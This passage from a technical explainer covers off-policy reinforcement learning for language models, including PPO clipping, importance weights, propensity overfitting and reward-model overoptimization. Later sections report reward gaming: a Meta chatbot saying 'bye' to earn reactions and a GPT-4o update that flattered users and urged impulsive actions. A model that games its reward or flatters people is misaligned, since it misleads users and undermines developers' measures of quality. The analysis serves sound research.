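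One large update can take a ratio from 1.1 to 3, because the gradient becomes zero only after the ratio has left the clipping range. For a good response, nothing then pulls the ratio back. Gradients from other tokens can also move it further outside the range, because all tokens share the same model parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that this can happen.

Tokens missing from the batch have no ratio to clip, and *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that their probabilities can drift freely. In the running example, suppose a single token decides between A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A small batch contains only A, which scores badly. The updates lower A's probability to 0.72, the edge of the band. The freed 0.18 could all go to C, raising its probability 19-fold to 0.19 while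 every ratio in the batch stays within the band.

If C does appear in the batch and scores well, the band has the opposite effect and removes C's gradient once C's probability exceeds 0.012. The limit for A is 1.08, which no probability can reach. *BandPO* (2026) criticizes fixed bands for cutting off learning earliest on good tokens that the model rarely writes.

Clipping also does nothing if the algorithm makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* by training a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number. Training was stable with two updates per batch. With only one, the reward rose at first and then collapsed, and the model drifted far from its starting point.

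They then used two updates per batch and removed the ratio's two functions, weighting and clipping, one at a time. Training barely changed without the weight ρ but became unstable without clipping. Two related algorithms gave similar results, but a third stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping. The ratios in this kind of training are close to 1, so the reweighting has little to correct. With logged feedback, however, the reweighting connects the old records to the new model.

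### The recent model and the logging policy

At the start of each round, the latest model generates a new batch and its probabilities become the denominators of the batch ratios, so every batch ratio returns to 1. The denominator of the importance weight never resets because it always comes from the logging policy.

The importance weight can therefore grow very large while the ratio in each batch stays small. If a response's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 updates, each on a new batch, it grows about 80-million-fold, though the ratio never exceeds 1.2 in any batch. Long responses can grow this much because their probabilities start out so small. In the running example, 24 rounds are enough to raise C's probability from 0.01 to 0.70, which gives it an importance weight of 70.

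Because PPO clips each token separately, the probability of a whole response can change much faster than that of any one token. If every token of a 200-token response becomes 1.2 times as probable within a single batch, the response becomes about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as probable, even though every token's ratio is still in the clipping band.

When a reward model fitted to the logs scores the batches, a batch ratio near 1 shows that the model is similar to a recent version of itself, but not whether the reward model was trained on similar responses. Many developers also add a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which at least compares the model with a fixed policy.

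### Ratios for tokens and for whole responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) are two widely used descendants of PPO. Both judge a response by comparing its score with those of other responses to the same prompt, but GRPO clips a separate ratio for each token, while GSPO clips one ratio for the whole response. *EPIC* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that developers have not settled on either method. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO, and Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet use GSPO.

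They also derive the exact weight for each token. For a given prompt, the difference in expected reward between the current model and the version that wrote the batch is

E[ Σ (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₜ) · Aₜ ]

where E averages over responses in the batch and the sum runs over token positions t. The product of ratios corrects for the probability of reaching position t as well as for the choice of token there. It leaves out the ratios of later tokens because the exact advantage Aₜ already averages over the ways the response could continue.

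GRPO introduces bias by keeping only ρₜ. In the earlier example of an answer that opens with an unlikely apology, each later token has an exact weight of 0.0001, but GRPO gives it a weight of 1. Shen and colleagues show that token-level weighting is a first-order approximation that ignores how a change at one position affects the weights at others. The approximation is good for short responses and ratios near 1.

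Weighting whole responses avoids this bias but adds variance. In the earlier example of 200 independent token ratios, each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.14, while their product has a standard deviation of about 7.

GSPO reduces the variance by using the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is their product raised to the power 1/T for a response of T tokens. This makes the correction depend on response length. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, GSPO's band ran from 0.9997 to 1.0004, which allows the full product to lie between 0.74 and 1.49 for a 1,000-token response and between 0.05 and 55 for a 10,000-token response.

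The geometric mean is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, point out that token ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1. They studied *masking*, which drops a whole response from training if its score exceeds a limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a mask based on the geometric mean, but only for bad responses. One real response of 8,619 tokens passed a limit of 0.5% because its geometric mean was within 0.25% of 1, even though 0.25% per token compounds to a factor of about 2 billion over that length.

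Their alternative averages the absolute values of the log ratios, so rises and falls can't cancel. With a limit equivalent to a ratio of 1.02, at most 9% of the tokens in any response that passes can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28. In a batch of 1,024 responses, this rule kept 161, while the geometric mean with a limit of 0.5% kept 355. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the new rule averaged 70.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 67.3% with the geometric mean and 64.1% without a mask. The rule still doesn't control the importance weight of a long response, because a limit of 1.02 allows the total probability of an 8,619-token response to change by a factor of up to 10⁷⁴.

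Li, Wu and colleagues instead take the t-th root of the running product of ratios at each position t, then clip the result. The root limits sudden jumps in the gradient but makes the weights inexact again. With their method, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with eight updates per batch averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks. DAPO, a GRPO variant and the best of the other clipping methods, averaged 35.5%, compared with 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO.

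### Reshaping the weights of stale responses

A response becomes stale when the model has changed since writing it. In the VESPO method, Shen and colleagues use the full product W of the token ratios, without adjusting for length, and replace it by

φ(W) = Wᵃ · exp( b · (1 − W) )

with a = 2 and b = 3 for good responses and a = 3 and b = 2 for bad ones. Any such change to the weights amounts to training on samples from a different distribution. They looked for a distribution that stays close to the one that produced the samples, leans towards the current model and keeps the average weight below a limit. The formula is the solution.

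| Original weight W | New weight, good response | New weight, bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00002 |

As in PPO, clipping removes the influence of good responses that have become much more likely and of bad responses that have become much less likely, but here it does so gradually.

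To test the method, Shen and colleagues split each large batch into N parts and updated the model on one part at a time, so the model had already been updated N − 1 times when it reached the last part. An automatic checker scored the answers to mathematics problems. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and N = 8, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks, GSPO 59.1% and GRPO 57.0%. With N = 64, VESPO averaged 61.8%, GSPO 47.6% and GRPO 48.6%. The advantage was smaller on other models: VESPO tied with the best alternative on an 8-billion-parameter model and led by 1.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter one.

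When they divided the log weight by the response length, training collapsed after about 350 steps. They conclude that length normalization makes long responses dominate the gradient. Another possible cause is that normalized weights are so close to 1 that the formula hardly reduces any of them, which would leave the model with almost no restraint. Li, Wu and colleagues found that normalization made training steadier when they scaled the clipping limits to match, so the collapse is weak evidence against normalization in general.

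In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which some processors write responses while others update the model. This saves time, but the responses can be many updates old. When training collapsed, the ESS of the whole-response weights fell first. Then the KL divergence between the model that wrote the responses and the current one rose sharply, and accuracy dropped. Of the clipping and masking rules they tried, capping the weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest but didn't prevent it. Masking whole responses by their full weight removed nearly all the responses.

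Their method keeps the cap of 8 and adds two controls. The first multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by

√( current ESS share / normal ESS share )

where the ESS share is the ESS divided by the batch size, and the normal share comes from training without a lag. If the share falls from 100% to 4%, the updates shrink to a fifth of their size. The calculation uses the weights before capping, so the cap can't hide the problem.

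The second control subtracts a baseline from every reward R to reduce the noise in the gradient:

b = Σ w² · |g|² · R / Σ w² · |g|²

Here w is the weight of a response and |g| is the length of the gradient of its log probability. Responses with large weights and gradients add the most noise, so they influence the baseline most.

| Task | Maximum lag (updates) | Accuracy without lag | GPU hours | Accuracy with lag | GPU hours |
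|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic | 10 | 38.4% | 143 | 41.9% | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 134 | 71.6% | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 420 | 27.8% | 169 |

Training remained stable even at a lag of 128 updates. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also reduced the risk of collapse, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

### Which results apply to fixed human feedback

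All of these 2026 experiments used stale or recent samples, but a program could check any answer the model wrote, and new responses kept replacing old ones. The gains in accuracy and stability therefore don't carry over to a fixed set of human ratings, which gets further out of date with every update. The mathematics of the ratios still applies, including the growth of their product with length and the bias from treating tokens separately.

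If we applied VESPO's formula to fixed logs from the running example, every weight would start at 1. As C's probability rose from 1% to 3%, its weight would fall to 0.02, and at 5% it would be 0.00015. C's records would then contribute almost nothing to further training, even though people like C best. With fresh samples, the next batch would contain more C, C's weight would return to 1, and its probability could keep rising.

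The learning-rate rule would fail differently. Of the two 100-record logs compared earlier, the one without C has ten times the ESS of the other, so the rule would make its updates about three times as large, even though that log contains no evidence about C.

An early method, A-LoL, trained on fixed data with clipped weights. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the responses people had preferred in about 143,000 conversations. A reward model scored these responses, and A-LoL discarded the ones that scored below expectation, roughly a third. It weighted each remaining response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.

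This denominator stays fixed, so the ratio measures the total change since training began. But a 52-billion-parameter model had written the logged responses, and the frozen model only imitated them, so the ratios were not true importance weights. A-LoL clipped them to between 0.1 and 1.9, and without clipping the model degenerated completely. In the published formula, the clipped weight multiplies the gradient of the log probability, so a response above the limit still becomes more likely, whereas in PPO its gradient would be zero.

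The weights added little to the final result. The average test reward was 57.3 with the weights, 56.4 with every weight set to 1, and 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. A variant with a separate weight for each token reached 57.6. These scores came from another reward model, so Baheti and colleagues also asked people to compare the new models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data. Among comparisons where most raters agreed, they judged the token-weighted model's responses safer in 63% and less safe in 14%, and more helpful in 49% and less helpful in 38%.

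## What do extreme weights show when a model is optimized against logged outcomes?

Developers can use an IPS estimate to train a model as well as to evaluate it, by adjusting the model to maximize the estimate. IPS is unbiased for any policy chosen without looking at the logs, but not for the policy with the highest estimate, because training favors policies whose estimates are high by chance.

In the running example, the logging policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean outcomes are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose every log of 100 records contains B nine times, and each record has the mean outcome for its kind. The policy with the highest estimate writes only one kind of response, and which kind depends on how often C appears in the log.

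| Times C appears | Chance | Policy with the highest estimate | Its estimate | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Always B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 37% | Always C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18% | Always C | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6% | Always C | 2.70 | 0.90 |

Averaged over all possible logs, the chosen policy's estimated value is 1.12 and its true value is 0.79. A policy that always writes C gives every C record a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100. If C appears twice and both readers rate it 1, the highest possible rating, the estimate is 2.

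C is the best response here, so the algorithm usually chooses well. But suppose that only 20% of readers gave C a 1 and the rest gave it a 0. The log would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one reader who liked C. In that case, the estimate for "always C" would be at least 1.0, well above B's 0.6, although its true value would be 0.2.

### Memorizing the logs and avoiding them

Most prompts in real logs occur only once, and a large model can learn a separate answer to each. Suppose the 100 records come from 100 different prompts, each with its own A, B and C. A model that memorizes the log gives every logged response probability 1, so its estimate is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.0. But it writes exactly what the old model wrote on those prompts, so the average outcome is still 0.513.

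The average weight in this case is 3, which is the number of possible responses to each prompt. A memorized response has a weight of 1 / π₀(y | x), and the average of this over the logging policy's responses is

Σ π₀(y | x) · 1 / π₀(y | x) = the number of possible responses

For text, these weights can be extremely large. If the logging policy gave each token a probability of one half, a memorized response of 200 tokens would have a weight of about 10⁶⁰, and one of 210 tokens would have a weight about 1,000 times larger. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the longest logged responses, and very little on how much people liked them.

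*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that IPS reaches its maximum when the model gives probability 1 to every logged response with a positive rating, even if the rating is poor. Training tends towards this state because each record pushes up the probability of its own response with a strength of w · r, its weight times its rating. As the response becomes more likely, its weight grows, which strengthens the push.

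If developers record outcomes as penalties, from −1 for the worst to 0 for the best, training only pushes the probabilities of logged responses down. IPS in effect gives unlogged responses a zero, which is the top rating on this scale. The estimate therefore reaches its maximum of 0 when the model gives no probability to any logged response, because all the weights are then zero. A model that always wrote C would achieve this if the log contained no C, but so would a model that wrote gibberish.

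Swaminathan and Joachims named the problem *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). A propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave to a response. In propensity overfitting, a model raises the estimate by changing the sum of the weights, whereas in ordinary overfitting it fits accidental patterns in the outcomes. The average weight, which should be close to 1, rises well above 1 if outcomes are positive and falls towards 0 if they are negative.

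Both effects appeared in experiments on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy, trained on 5% of the data, guessed a set of labels for each item, and the feedback was the number of wrong labels. The table gives the average weight after training, and the errors on one dataset, TMC, which has 22 possible labels. All four methods also used clipping and a variance penalty, explained below.

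| Training objective | Average weight on the four datasets | Average weight on TMC | Wrong labels per item on TMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, negative outcomes | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.00 | 17.3 |
| IPS, positive outcomes | 1.23 to 5.35 | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Self-normalized IPS, negative outcomes | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.08 |
| Self-normalized IPS, positive outcomes | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.07 |

The logging policy made 3.44 errors per item on TMC, and random guessing would make 11. IPS training with negative outcomes produced a model that did much worse than random guessing, because it learned to avoid the logged answers, in which most labels were right. The two IPS rows use the same feedback and differ only in where zero falls on the outcome scale.

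### Penalizing variance

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, had already proposed a way to limit the damage. Because IPS gets noisier as a policy moves away from the logging policy, they choose the policy with the best guaranteed value instead of the one with the highest estimate. *Counterfactual risk minimization* maximizes

V̂(M) − λ · √( s² / n )

where V̂(M) is clipped IPS with cap M, s² is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted outcomes, n is the number of records and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

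Suppose again that C appears twice in 100 records and gets a rating of 1 both times. For the policy that always writes C, those two records contribute 100 each and the other 98 contribute nothing, so the standard error √(s²/n) is 1.41. With λ = 1, the policy's score is 2 − 1.41 = 0.59, which still beats the old model's 0.51. With λ = 1.5, its score is −0.11 and the old model scores higher. The choice of λ therefore decides which model is selected, and two records are too few to determine the right value.

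The formula comes from a theorem. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the following holds for every policy at once with probability at least 1 − γ:

V(π) ≥ V̂(M) − √( 18 · s² · Q / n ) − 15 · M · Q / (n − 1)

Here Q = ln(10N / γ), and N measures how many distinguishable policies the model could learn. The guarantee covers all policies, including whichever one the algorithm picks. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small, the gap between the estimate and the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n.

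In practice the theorem justifies the form of the penalty but guarantees little about a particular model. Even if N were 1, the last term would be 80 with a cap of 100, a γ of 5% and a log of 100 records. It would take about 80,000 records to bring that term down to 0.1, and more for a language model, whose N is enormous.

In tests on the same four datasets, the variance penalty reduced errors on TMC from 2.81 to 2.20 per item, but by only 0.3% to 3% on the other three. With a different optimization algorithm, the reductions ranged from 2% to 25%. As Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy more deterministic, the gains shrank until the trained model only matched a policy that always picks the logging policy's most probable answer. They note that if the logging policy can't give some responses, one can easily construct cases in which learning fails however large the log becomes.

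The variance penalty can't prevent a model from avoiding the logs. A policy that avoids every logged response has all its weights at zero, so its variance is also zero and it gets a perfect score on both terms. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale the outcomes so that the worst possible one is 0 and the best is 1. This in effect gives unlogged responses the worst possible rating, which they argue is the tightest safe assumption without further information. But a large λ can still make every other policy's score negative, in which case a policy that avoids the logs has the highest score, 0.

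Calculating the penalty exactly also requires a pass through the entire log, which *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) says does not scale well. For a language model, this would mean recalculating the probability of every logged response after each update. Swaminathan and Joachims reduced the computation by replacing the penalty with a simpler upper bound that they recalculated once per pass.

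### Dividing by the average weight

Self-normalized IPS addresses propensity overfitting more directly. Memorizing the whole log no longer improves a model's estimated score, because it raises the numerator and the denominator together. Where the rating scale puts its zero also no longer affects which model scores best. In the table above, self-normalization kept the average weight between 0.82 and 0.98 and reduced test errors on all four datasets. But Swaminathan and Joachims found that it still needed the variance penalty. Without it, the method made 3.61 errors per item on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy.

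Lawrence and colleagues explain that self-normalization can fail because the estimate reaches its maximum if the model gives some probability to a single top-rated response and none to any lower-rated logged response. The model can then do anything on the other prompts, and the probability taken from logged responses may go to worse outputs. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related problem in recommender systems, where moving the policy to the edge of the logged actions, or past it, raises the estimate by shrinking its denominator.

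The average weight may not reveal that an estimate depends on very few ratings. Suppose that in a log of 100 prompts, one C response with a rating of 1 has a weight of 100, and the other 99 responses have weights of zero because the model never produces them. The average weight is 1, and both IPS and self-normalized IPS return a perfect score of 1.0. But the effective sample size (ESS) is also 1, so both estimates depend on one person's rating.

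*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if the ESS is below 1% of the records. This rule would reject an estimate dominated by a single record in a log of 10,000, but not in a log of 100. It would also accept the estimate of 2 for the policy that always writes C, because its ESS is 2, which is 2% of the 100 records. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of effective records as well as a minimum share.

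A more general safeguard is to set aside part of the log and use it only after training. IPS is unbiased on those records because they played no part in choosing the policy. In the example, the estimate of 2 would fall to 0.9 on average. Poor overlap would still make the estimate noisy. A single set of 100 new records would have a 37% chance of containing no C, which would make the estimate zero.

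Another option is to give the policy fewer choices. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) keeps the language model frozen and uses logged feedback only to learn which prompt to give it for each user. This prevents the policy from memorizing individual sentences, but the model doesn't learn to write anything new.

### Early tests on translation

In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017), Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler trained translation systems on logs that contained only the old system's most probable translation of each sentence. Every other translation had a logging probability of zero, which is a structural violation. They simulated human ratings with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference translation.

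On German talks, the old system scored 22.8. Training with a self-normalized objective raised this by 0.7 points, and adding an outcome model with a tuned multiplier increased the gain to 2.0 points. A system trained on the correct translations gained 2.8 points. On French news, the same two methods gained 0.9 and 1.1 points.

Training could succeed despite the missing translations because the system scored translations with a small set of features that all sentences shared. A rating of one translation therefore affected the probabilities of many others. The outcome model used the same kind of features, so it could also score translations that were not in the log. Lawrence and colleagues argue that the doubly robust objective avoids the failures of IPS because these scores guide where the freed probability goes. But the benefit depends on how accurately the outcome model scores translations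 that no one rated.

The evaluation results were much weaker. Lawrence and colleagues also sampled 10,000 translations at random and used them to estimate the score of the system trained on correct translations. The average errors ranged from 1 to 8 BLEU points, depending on the estimator and the language, and most were larger than any gain from training. A method can therefore improve a model without reliably estimating how good the model has become.

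### Causal preference optimization

Lin and colleagues applied this approach to large language models in 2024. They describe their work as the first to treat optimizing these models as a causal inference problem, although the translation studies had used the same estimators on text. Their method, *causal preference optimization* (CPO), trains the model to maximize the IPS estimate of its policy value, calculated from texts that readers rated individually.

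The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model m̂. Ordinarily, that part of the estimator needs new responses from the model being trained, which changes at every step. To avoid generating them, Lin and colleagues draw m texts ỹ once from a fixed model π_f and reweight them:

(1/n) Σ [ π(yᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ) ] · (rᵢ − m̂(yᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [ π(ỹⱼ) / π_f(ỹⱼ) ] · m̂(ỹⱼ)

This provably keeps the guarantee of the ordinary doubly robust estimator. But the second sum now contains importance weights too, so the trained model must also overlap with the fixed one. If the predictions are positive, training can inflate this sum by raising the probability of all m texts.

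They tested both methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on the texts in each dataset. One dataset contained social media comments that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful or not. The other contained short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, and readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' continuations of 2,000 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

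| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning only | 51.7% (49.5–53.9) | 52.8% (50.6–55.0) |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning only | 52.4% (50.2–54.6) | 47.7% (45.5–49.9) |
| CPO against the outcome model only | 53.8% (51.6–56.0) | 54.2% (52.0–56.4) |
| DR-CPO against the outcome model only | 56.0% (53.8–58.2) | 48.2% (46.0–50.4) |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% (49.6–54.0) | 44.1% (41.9–46.3) |

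The gains over plain fine-tuning are at most 3 percentage points, and on the Hong Kong texts DR-CPO did worse than no optimization. Lin and colleagues expected small changes because they updated only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. The judgements were also noisy, which pulls win rates towards 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22.

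They attribute the poor Hong Kong result to the difficulty of predicting readers' responses. The second set of weights may also have contributed, because the fixed model was the original Llama 2, whose texts would rarely resemble these short political passages.

In another test, the researchers reversed all the ratings used to train the outcome model. As expected, this hurt the method that relied on the outcome model alone. But DR-CPO improved, and the version with reversed ratings won 54% of comparisons against the version with correct ratings. Lin and colleagues cite the test as evidence of robustness but don't explain the improvement. If DR-CPO did better with reversed ratings, its outcome model can't have been providing much useful information.

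### Is overlap really "unlikely to be binding"?

Lin and colleagues' example, in which each reader receives a text drawn at random from a fixed corpus, conflicts with their expectation that overlap is "unlikely to be binding." In a corpus of 10,000 texts, each has a logging probability of 1/10,000. If a language model gives a 200-token text a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, that text's weight is 10⁻⁵⁶. When each text has one rating, the average weight equals the probability that the model reproduces some text in the corpus word for word. For any ordinary model this is practically zero, and so is the IPS estimate. The policy with the highest estimate always outputs the top-rated text.

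The experiments avoid this outcome because Lin and colleagues instead take the logging probabilities from a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the corpus. They justify this as a correction for chance differences between a text's theoretical probability and its frequency in the sample. But the change from 10⁻⁴ to something like 10⁻⁶⁰ is large, because it replaces a distribution over 10,000 texts with one over all possible text. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased for any outcome model requires known logging probabilities, so it no longer applies.

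A good reply to this objection is that the corpus is itself a sample from a wider population, such as all the comments that people might post on certain forums. If we count the collection of the corpus as part of the logging process, a new comment has a positive probability even though it isn't in the corpus, so any remaining violation is practical rather than structural. The fine-tuned model gives a reasonable estimate of that probability.

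This works for the hate speech comments, which people wrote freely. It doesn't work for the Hong Kong texts, which researchers assembled by choosing two or three of seven themes and filling them in from a pool of about 20 short passages. Even if every theme had its own 20 passages, there would be fewer than 300,000 combinations, ignoring order, and none could contain a newly written sentence. Readers might well respond to a new passage about bravery much as they did to the old ones, but that is an assumption about outcomes and doesn't follow from overlap.

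Even where the reply works, it only makes the importance weights finite. They could still be too large to be useful, and the paper doesn't report their average, their maximum or the ESS. It mentions in a footnote that the reported rewards were "stabilized" against numerical overflow and underflow, but long texts can make this necessary even when the two models are similar.

The weights probably started close to 1, because the trained model and the model that supplied the logging probabilities were both copies of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same texts. The ratio would then measure how far training had moved the model from its starting point, as in A-LoL. A value near 1 would not show that the starting point matched the logs. The small win rates suggest that the models didn't move far, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the remark about overlap.

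CPO's objective can also lead to propensity overfitting. The Hong Kong ratings run from 0 to 100, so the objective rewards raising the probability of every text rated above 0. The paper describes neither a variance penalty nor centring of the ratings. Training for only three passes with few adjustable parameters may have kept the problem from becoming serious.

### Large weights and bad text

If a few weights are very large, the estimate depends on the ratings in those few records. If the model was also trained to maximize the estimate, training may have increased those weights because the records had unusually high ratings or unusually low logging probabilities. Both are reasons to distrust the estimate, but neither is evidence that people would dislike the new text. In the example, the policy that always writes C has a weight of 100 on every C record, yet it has the highest true value of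 any policy.

Large weights also don't show that the model has learned to get good ratings without giving better answers. A model can do this with responses that are common in the logs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love Reaction on Meta's chatbot. After training with a strong emphasis on these reactions, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, the chatbot said goodbye at every turn.

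The average importance weight of responses containing "bye" was therefore only about 2.8 / 0.72 = 3.9, and a log of 1 million examples would contain thousands of these responses. The logged reactions also correctly predicted how users would respond. In a live test with at least a million prompts per model, the rate of Love Reactions rose by 28%. If "bye" messages remained twice as likely to earn a reaction, they accounted for about 2 percentage points of that rise. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The problem was that a Love Reaction is an imperfect measure of a good answer, and better overlap would not have fixed that.

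This evidence is limited because a word can be common in the logs while a particular use of it is rare. The logs may have contained few conversations in which the chatbot said goodbye four times in a row, so the figures for "bye" alone can't rule out poor overlap for those conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

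The language model wrote new responses during training, and the reward signals scored them. No user had rated those responses, so the thumbs data must have affected training through some kind of outcome model. Propensity overfitting in the strict sense requires importance weights, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its account. The related danger with an outcome model is overoptimization, in which training leads the language model to responses that the outcome model scores too highly.

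The published facts fit two explanations. The first is that the logs already contained many agreeable responses, users gave them more thumbs-up ratings, and the outcome model correctly predicted that they would do so again. In that case overlap was adequate, and the fault lay in using immediate approval to measure quality. The second is that the updated model became more sycophantic than almost anything in the logs, and the outcome model extrapolated from mildly agreeable responses to extreme ones that people would have rated badly.

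Some evidence supports the first explanation. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

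But an average over many ordinary conversations can hide bad reactions in a few extreme ones, where overlap is most likely to fail. OpenAI did not publish importance weights, a KL divergence or a count of logged responses similar to the updated model's. To decide between the explanations, it would need to collect the updated model's most sycophantic responses, count how many rated responses in the logs resembled them, and compare their predicted ratings with the ratings users gave in the trial. Accurate predictions and many similar logged responses would suggest that the thumbs ratings were the problem. Predictions that were much too high and few similar logged responses would suggest a failure of overlap.

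## How far can a model be trained before the logged feedback stops being a guide?

*Overoptimization* happens when training favours responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model's score can then keep rising after the true quality of the responses has levelled off or begun to fall. This problem may have affected GPT-4o.

### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because it requires new ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of each response. They used this *gold* model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

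They then optimized the language model against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning (RL), here with PPO, changes the model. In both cases the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

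RL: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficient a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the RL curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

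The horizontal axis of these curves measures lost overlap, because the starting model wrote the responses that the proxies were trained on and is therefore also the logging policy.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, half of every rise in the proxy's score would be a real improvement, so the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths in the logs, so the proxy learns to reward length, and training then produces answers far longer than people want.

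More feedback raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Developers commonly reduce the reward by a *KL penalty*, which is β times the model's KL divergence from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this keeps the model close to the text the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any KL divergence, it raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

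Developers can also reweight the old comparisons to suit the changed model, or collect new ones. If they retrain the reward model on fresh feedback in k equal stages, the RL formula predicts an extra gold score of b · d · ln k, provided a and b stay the same throughout.

### How much training a given amount of feedback supports

The same pattern appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

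Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192 (8 nats).

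This peak increased linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a formula based on √M and 57% for one based on M. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth in the peak than for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward from any method of using the comparisons:

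gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

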